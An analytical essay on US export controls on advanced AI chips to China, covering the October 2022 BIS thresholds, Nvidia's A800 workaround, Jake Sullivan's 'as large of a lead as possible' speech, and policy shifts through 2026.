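*Biden to hit China with broader curbs* (Freifeld and Alper, 2022), published by Reuters on September 12, reported that the administration planned to broaden its restrictions on AI chips and chipmaking tools in October. Commerce would base new regulations on the letters to KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials. The report relied on several unnamed people, who were right about the content and the month.

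### From the A100 to two numbers

Nvidia did not disclose the exact thresholds in the letter it received. The October 7 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), has the same structure and gives numerical thresholds. A chip needs a license for China if it meets the thresholds for both processing performance and data rate.

For processing performance, BIS takes the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, and multiplies it by the bit length of those operations, meaning the size of the numbers involved. The result must be 4,800 or more:

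operations per second (in trillions) × bit length ≥ 4,800

Multiplying trillions of operations per second by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. According to Nvidia's data sheet, the A100 can do 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Either way, the product is 4,992. If a chip's score varies with bit length, BIS uses the highest score.

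BIS uses a chip's theoretical maximum speed, which it takes to be the highest speed the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. It does not count the extra speed some chips gain from "sparsity", a technique that skips calculations involving zeros. Nvidia's data sheet for the A100 also gives a 16-bit speed with sparsity of 624 trillion operations per second, and counting that figure would double the chip's score to 9,984.

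The data rate test adds up how fast a chip can send data to and receive data from other chips over all its connections, excluding those to ordinary working memory. The threshold is 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). This rate matters for AI because developers train large models on many chips at once. The chips have to keep exchanging results, so slow connections make even a fast processor spend more of its time waiting.

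AMD lists the MI250 at 362.1 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with eight links of up to 100 GB/s each. AnandTech lists the MI100 at 184.6 trillion. The table also includes the A800, which Nvidia made for China after the rule came out.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | Score (threshold 4,800) | Main chip-to-chip links (threshold 600 GB/s) | License needed under the October 7 rule? |
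|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Yes |
| AMD MI250 | 362.1 | 5,794 | 800 GB/s | Yes |
| AMD MI100 | 184.6 | 2,954 | Makes no difference | No |
| Nvidia A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No |

The A100 exceeds the performance threshold by only 4 percent. Its main links exactly match the data rate threshold, and a slower standard connection adds another 64 GB/s. BIS evidently drew its line just under the A100, as the letter had done in words. Kendler described the chip controls as applying only to "the most advanced chips and supercomputers that exist today", though the A100 was by then more than two years old.

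The MI250 is a less clear case than the table suggests. AnandTech pointed out that it appears to a computer as two processors, and each half alone would score only about 2,900. BIS's test adds up all the processing units on a chip, so the MI250 needs a license if the whole package counts as one chip. AMD evidently read its letter that way.

The MI100 falls so far below the performance threshold that its data rate doesn't matter. The two AMD chips came out only about a year apart, so a fixed threshold can separate one generation from the next quite sharply.

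Nvidia got around the rule because it covered only chips that met both tests, as the August letter had. On August 31 the company was already telling investors that it would try to meet Chinese demand with products the requirement didn't cover. Tom's Hardware suggested the A30, a considerably weaker chip. Nvidia instead made a better substitute, the A800, by cutting the A100's main links from 600 to 400 GB/s. Including the 64 GB/s connection, the A800's total was only 464 GB/s.

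The A800 kept all of the A100's processing performance, so it was just as fast on tasks that fitted on one chip. On larger jobs, it was slower only when the chips had to wait for data. The BIS test covers any chip "programmable to have" the higher data rate, so a software limit that the customer could remove would not have exempted the A800. Nvidia made a similar version of the H100, the H800.

The data rate test probably had a sensible purpose, since it kept the rule from covering fast gaming chips that do not need such links. But it also made the control on AI chips much easier to comply with than "equivalent to the A100" implies. In October 2023 BIS changed the test so that a data center chip with a score of 4,800 or more needed a license regardless of its data rate, which ended unlicensed sales of the A800 and H800.

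### Why the letter came in August

Officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy the H100. An is-informed letter let them do so because it stopped new shipments from Nvidia the same day. A public proposal would have given Chinese buyers months to order A100s and perhaps early H100s.

The other explanation is Taiwan, which Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited on August 2, 2022. China fired missiles into the sea around the island and sent almost two hundred aircraft into its air defense identification zone in the week after she left. One former official told The Wire China that this created an "enabling environment" for the controls and that "steps that were well under way became all the more urgent", but said the controls were not a direct response to China's military exercises.

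This is one anonymous person's recollection from three years later, and an official has an obvious reason to deny that a major policy was a reaction to a crisis. But the order of events supports the denial. BIS had written to the toolmakers in July, before Pelosi landed, and Biden had approved the China controls months earlier. The visit can't explain the policy, though it might explain why the Nvidia letter went out in August and not, say, in October with the rule.

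### Criticism of the letters, and their later use

Restricting companies by individual letter lets their competitors keep selling. At BIS's October briefing, the person who asked about AMD's chips also raised the fact that computer manufacturers that build A100s into their own machines had received no letters. Kendler confirmed that October 21, when the new chip controls took effect, was the last day to ship such computers to China without a license. For eight weeks, Nvidia could not send its own DGX computers to customers in China, but another manufacturer with A100s in stock apparently could. The same would have been true of any chip designer with a product as good as the A100 and no letter from BIS.

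Secrecy makes this worse. Companies that get no letter have to infer the government's position from other companies' filings, and Nvidia's described the threshold for restricted chips only approximately. Recipients also can't point out problems before the government sends a letter, as the trouble over the H100 showed.

The government's answer is that it generally turns the letters into public rules, as it did in 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presented the October 7 rule as building on "company-specific actions", and the law firm Hogan Lovells (2022) read it as codifying the letters to chip companies and toolmakers. The chip controls then applied to every seller and, through the FDPR, to chips made abroad. This addressed the unequal treatment but not the lack of consultation. BIS accepted comments until December 12, 2022, more than seven weeks after the last of the new controls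 had taken effect.

BIS has also used a notice to one company to speed up a public rule. It announced its October 2023 revision to take effect in November. On October 23, less than a week after the announcement, the government told Nvidia that the controls on its data center chips applied immediately, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). The most likely reason is that Chinese customers could otherwise have bought more A800s and H800s in the remaining weeks.

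In April 2025 the Trump administration used a letter to go beyond the published rules, and Nvidia revealed that it would need a license to sell China the H20, a chip it had designed to stay within the 2023 limits. Fortune (2025) reported in August that Nvidia's quarterly sales to customers with billing addresses in China had fallen to $2.8 billion, from $3.7 billion a year earlier, although a billing address does not always show where the chips go. The administration reversed the ban that summer, which is easier to do with a letter than with a published rule. In April 2026 BIS again sent letters about chipmaking tools, restricting shipments to Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry.

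## Sullivan's September 2022 speech and the policy it announced

On September 16, 2022, about two weeks after Nvidia disclosed its letter and three weeks before the October 7 rule, Jake Sullivan gave a speech on technology strategy. The host was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that Eric Schmidt had founded to continue the work of the AI commission he had chaired. Most of the speech had nothing to do with export controls, but in a few sentences in the middle he replaced one aim for them with another.

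### The passage in its place

In the White House's published text, Sullivan divided the strategy into four "pillars": investing in American science and industry, attracting talent, protecting technology advantages, and working with allies. He expected three families of technology to matter most over the next decade: computing (including chips and AI), biotechnology and clean energy. Export controls came under the third pillar, along with investment screening, cybersecurity and intellectual property.

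Sullivan said the United States had long tried to keep "relative" advantages over competitors in certain key technologies, on a sliding scale under which "we need to stay only a couple of generations ahead". He argued that this approach no longer suited the strategic environment. In foundational technologies, such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

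Sullivan asserted the middle step without explaining what had changed. Elsewhere in the speech he said that advances in computing were driving military modernization, and he warned of a competitor "determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership". He left out the idea, common among his staff, that small differences in computing power would compound into large differences in AI.

Sullivan also didn't name China in the export-control passage, only "competitors". He named it twice in the speech, once on science education and once on rules to stop subsidized chip companies from investing there. Paraphrases of the passage tend to add China. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at a consulting firm, describes the aim as an "absolute or as large as possible" lead over China in key technology areas. He is surely right that China was the target,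 given what BIS did three weeks later, but his paraphrase also adds "absolute", which rules out the trade-offs that "as large as possible" allows. It also applies the aim too broadly. Sullivan called leadership in all three families of technology a national security imperative, but he asked for the largest possible lead only in "certain technologies", and his only examples were chips.

Sullivan said in the speech that the administration fully intended to give industry a chance to comment "at the right time", but BIS put the October 7 rule into force before taking any comments.

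### The lesson from Russia

Sullivan's second claim was that export controls could impose costs on an adversary and, over time, weaken its forces in the field. A traditional control keeps a particular item, such as a radar component, away from a foreign army. Sullivan said the measures against Russia had shown that controls could do more than this. As evidence, he said Russia had resorted to putting chips from dishwashers into military equipment.

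That is weak evidence for a general claim. The controls on Russia were less than seven months old, and investigators kept finding Western chips in Russian missiles. Sullivan also did not discuss how China's case differed. The United States and its allies had acted together against Russia in response to an invasion, and China had done nothing comparable. Penalties meant to change a government's behavior work best if the government can get them lifted by changing it, but a policy of keeping the largest possible lead has no such condition for ending. Sullivan called the use of controls to impose costs a new "strategic asset" and moved on to investment screening, without saying that the United States would use controls this way against China.

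### Whether the sliding scale had been policy

Sullivan said the United States had "maintained" the sliding scale. The best evidence for this is GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a study of China's chip industry by Congress's audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office. In March 2001 the head of export administration at Commerce and a senior Pentagon official told the auditors that the government used controls on chipmaking tools to keep China at least two generations behind the commercial state of the art, though this was not a written policy. Two generations then meant about three to four years.

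When GAO circulated a draft, Commerce, Defense and State all denied that keeping China two generations behind was US policy. Commerce undercut its denial by writing in its comments that it limited certain tool exports to China to "two generations behind state-of-the-art levels", with exceptions for American-owned factories there. That January, the president of the Semiconductor Industry Association had also told a congressional commission that this was the policy objective, and complained that it was failing. GAO called it a practice rather than a policy, which seems right.

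The complaint was justified. GAO found that China's best factories were already at most one generation behind. From 1997 to 2000 the government approved about 65 percent of applications to sell China chipmaking tools and denied only 0.4 percent by value. The other countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a 33-member group that coordinates export controls, did not think China's purchases were a problem, so a delay in Washington could move a sale to another country. SMIC ordered a machine for making chip patterns from ETEC, a California company, but canceled when the license took too long and bought a Swedish machine instead. Commerce then approved a more advanced ETEC model for SMIC. In a 2008 update, GAO still found China one generation behind.

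The two-generation figure reappeared in NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021), the AI commission's detailed recommendations, as a "proposed U.S. policy goal" of staying two generations ahead of China in designing and making leading chips. The word "proposed" suggests that the government had not yet adopted this goal. To reach it, the commission wanted the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to adopt a presumption of denial for lithography machines that could make chips at 16 nm or below. Its draft executive order described controls as a way to slow competitors, "not stop them in their tracks". But the commission had already moved some way toward Sullivan's position, arguing in *Chapter 14* that controls should hold back rivals' own industries as well as prevent transfers of sensitive equipment.

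Sullivan was rejecting both an informal practice from around 2000 that had not worked and a target that the commission had proposed 18 months earlier. He was speaking to the commission's successor. The history can support his conclusion, since a modest aim had produced a smaller gap than intended. But it also suggests that the size of the aim was not the main problem. Controls on tools failed because other countries sold the tools, and a larger target would not have changed that.

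### A fixed gap and a maximum gap

Suppose the best American chip doubles in performance with each generation, starting at 100 units, and that China is at first allowed to buy chips two generations old.

| Generation | Best American chip | Best chip China may buy, two-generation gap | Best chip China may buy, limit never raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 200 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 400 | 100 | 25 |
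| 4 | 800 | 200 | 25 |

With a two-generation gap, the permitted chip improves whenever the best chip does and always has a quarter of its performance. If the limit never moves, the permitted chip falls from a quarter of the best chip's performance to one thirty-second. A government that wants the largest possible lead could still raise the limit for commercial or diplomatic reasons, but a better American chip would no longer be a reason in itself to do so.

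The October 7 rule set a performance threshold of 4,800, with no provision for raising it as chips improved. BIS kept the same number when it revised the rule in 2023. The H100 already scored more than three times the threshold.

The table describes only what China may buy. Chinese factories can narrow the gap by making their own chips, and Triolo points out that Chinese companies can make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

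### Who calls it a doctrine

The label "doctrine" came from commentators. Sullivan did not use the word in the speech, and there is no sign that he has adopted it since. Within days of the October 7 rule, Jordan Schneider, host of ChinaTalk, used "Sullivan Tech Doctrine" in *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf*. The Swedish think tank ISDP (2023) used the same phrase. Triolo writes of "what I have called the 'Sullivan Doctrine'" and applies it to the "small yard, high fence" idea as well as to the maximum lead, so the label does not always mean the same thing.

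Kevin Wolf, the former Commerce official, told Schneider why the speech seemed to deserve a grand name. After the Cold War, the United States and its allies built their controls around lists of items with an identifiable use in weapons. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 directed Commerce to look beyond those lists for "emerging and foundational" technologies, but Congress did not define what national security meant in that wider setting, and neither did the Trump administration or, until September 2022, the Biden administration. By March 2021 Commerce had not identified any technologies under that part of the law, according to NSCAI. Wolf thought Sullivan had supplied the missing idea that a government could control an ordinary commercial chip because of everything that depends on it, even if nobody had adapted it for a weapon.

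ISDP calls the doctrine the end product of the 2018 law, though this is truer of the thinking than of the legal method. Wolf noted that BIS expressly avoided the law's "emerging and foundational" provisions for the October 7 rule because they would have required it to take public comments first.

### "Small yard, high fence"

On October 12, five days after the rule came out, Sullivan spoke at Georgetown University to launch Biden's National Security Strategy, and this time he named China. He described the new restrictions as "carefully tailored" and based on "straightforward national security concerns", including hypersonic missiles and mass surveillance (White House, 2022). He also used the phrase "small yard, high fence", which he said think tanks and universities had used for years. It meant that the government would protect few technologies, but protect them strictly. Chokepoints for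 foundational technologies had to be inside the yard.

The two speeches are easy to reconcile on paper. The yard determines which technologies the policy covers, and the maximum lead determines how far behind the United States tries to keep a competitor in them. Sullivan called the protected technologies "foundational" both times, and he told the Georgetown audience that the strategy closely followed what he had set out a few weeks before. Wolf's first reading of the rule supports Sullivan's account. Wolf saw "not a broad decoupling agenda" but a tailored measure that tried to leave the trade in older chips alone.

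Triolo argues that the two aims conflict in practice. He writes that officials never settled what "advanced" meant and that chip technology kept improving. The rule set its threshold for processors at 16 or 14 nm when leading factories were already producing at 7 and 5 nm. Each product that Nvidia designed to stay under the limits then became a reason for new limits, and each control on chips became a reason to control chipmaking tools and the toolmakers' suppliers. By his count, BIS has put more than a thousand Chinese firms on the Entity List since 2022.

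A simpler version of this argument doesn't depend on officials wanting more. A fixed limit covers more ordinary products each year as chips improve. The threshold of 4,800 was aimed at data center processors, but Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 4090, already exceeded it when it went on sale in October 2022. The card stayed outside the rule only because of the data rate test, and it came under the controls when BIS dropped that test in 2023. To keep both of Sullivan's promises, a government would have to keep removing items that no longer matter, but the Biden administration's revisions mostly added items.

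Triolo's firm advises companies on China, and the manufacturers he wants to free from controls have a lot of money at stake. His point about the moving frontier is still sound. His claim that the policy covered entire supply chains for wind turbines and batteries is weaker, because he treats every technology Sullivan called important as one Sullivan proposed to control.

### The objections of Raimondo, Nvidia and Beijing

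Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the official in charge of the controls, told the Wall Street Journal in December 2024, a month before leaving office, that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand". She thought federal spending on American chip factories and research mattered more than export controls. A year earlier she had said almost the opposite, in a remark that CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* quotes: the United States was a couple of years ahead, and "No way are we going to let them catch up." The statements are compatible if the American lead comes mainly from faster progress at home, which was the subject of Sullivan's first two pillars.

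Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that nearly half the world's AI developers are in China and that the United States should want them working on American chips, because otherwise their money would go to Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. ITIF (2025), a think tank that technology companies help fund, raised the same concern when it attacked the 2025 restrictions, noting that Nvidia had reported a $5.5 billion loss from them. It argued that chip firms need foreign sales to pay for each new generation of chips, so a control meant to protect the American lead could shrink it.

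The weight this deserves depends on whether Chinese chipmakers can take over the market. *The Lithography Loophole*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, argues that so far they can't. Allied controls kept EUV machines out of China, Huawei makes a small fraction of what the American-led industry does, and Chinese AI companies lack the computing power to serve users abroad. AEI therefore wants tighter rules on chipmaking tools, including a presumption of denial for all of China. Triolo thinks Chinese toolmakers are improving in these chipmakers' factories because they have no American competition there. AEI could be right about the present and Triolo about the next decade, so the aim is hard to judge by results so far.

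Beijing objected to the aim itself. China's foreign ministry accused Washington in October 2022 of abusing export controls to preserve its technological dominance, and in December China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization. Sullivan replied at the Brookings Institution in April 2023 that the controls were not a "technology blockade" and covered only a narrow slice of technology. Wolf had found nothing in the rule to suggest a purely economic goal. But he also said that most buyers of advanced chips are civilian, so pursuing the largest possible lead in chips will slow China's civilian industries too, whatever the motive. Beijing could argue its case more easily from Sullivan's September wording than from the narrower military reasons he gave in October.

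On April 4, 2025, China began requiring licenses to export seven rare earth elements and the magnets made from them, which go into cars and missile guidance systems. It widened the controls that October and then suspended the expansion. Triolo treats China's controls as a response to the US chip controls, but those were probably only part of the reason, because President Trump had announced sweeping tariffs two days before the April measure.

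### The aim under Trump

The second Trump administration has pursued no single aim. ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025) recounts that the administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, reversed the decision in July, and began issuing licenses in August after Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. ITIF could not tell whether the policy was meant to win trade concessions, raise money or protect the American lead. Taking a share of the revenue does not protect the lead, because the chip is just as useful to its Chinese buyer. According to Triolo, Beijing was irritated by American talk of keeping China "addicted" to American technology, and probably told its companies not to buy the H20 anyway.

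In December 2025 Trump approved sales of the H200, a much stronger chip that Nvidia had not weakened for China. Huang and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had persuaded him by arguing that the H200 was a full generation, or more than 18 months, behind the best chips. The sliding scale had used the same reasoning, but with a gap of two generations instead of one. Sullivan publicly criticized the decision, saying that China's main problem was a shortage of advanced computing power and that Trump was solving it for them.

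BIS put the change into the regulations on January 15, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The conditions, set out in the Federal Register, include:

- total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States;
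- the sales may not divert foundry capacity from chips for American users;
- the buyer must screen its own customers to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

The first condition brings back a relative advantage by limiting how many chips China can buy instead of how good they are. The limit rises whenever American customers buy more. Triolo would go further and move the definition of "advanced" forward with each chip generation, for instance to Nvidia's Rubin chips of 2026 or the later Feynman design, and to factories at 3 or 2 nm.

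Despite the permission, the US government had approved no H200 exports by late February 2026, and Triolo doubted that Beijing would let Chinese companies accept conditions such as revealing their customers. Nvidia later halted licensed shipments.

Washington meanwhile tightened its rules on chips outside China. In May the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters that they still needed a license to supply advanced chips to any company based in China or with an ultimate parent there, wherever the company operated. Chinese companies could still rent access to the chips in other companies' data centers. McQue (2026) calls this a loophole in the ban on physical sales and gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of selling such access.

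On September 16, 2022, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan announced a change in the aim of US export controls in a speech at the Special Competitive Studies Project's Global Emerging Technologies Summit. He said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale" approach, which sought to keep it only a couple of generations ahead of competitors. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, it now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible." Three weeks later, on October 7, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced rules restricting China's access to advanced computing chips and the equipment used to make advanced semiconductors.

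The rule also treats remote access to powerful AI chips as an export, so Chinese companies now need a license to rent large blocks of them abroad. Providers have until February 17, 2027, to get a license or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarizes findings by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Companies have delayed or canceled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule, by the firm's count. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train more of their models at home and run the finished models overseas. If they do, they will have more use for chips inside China, including any that Washington agrees to license.
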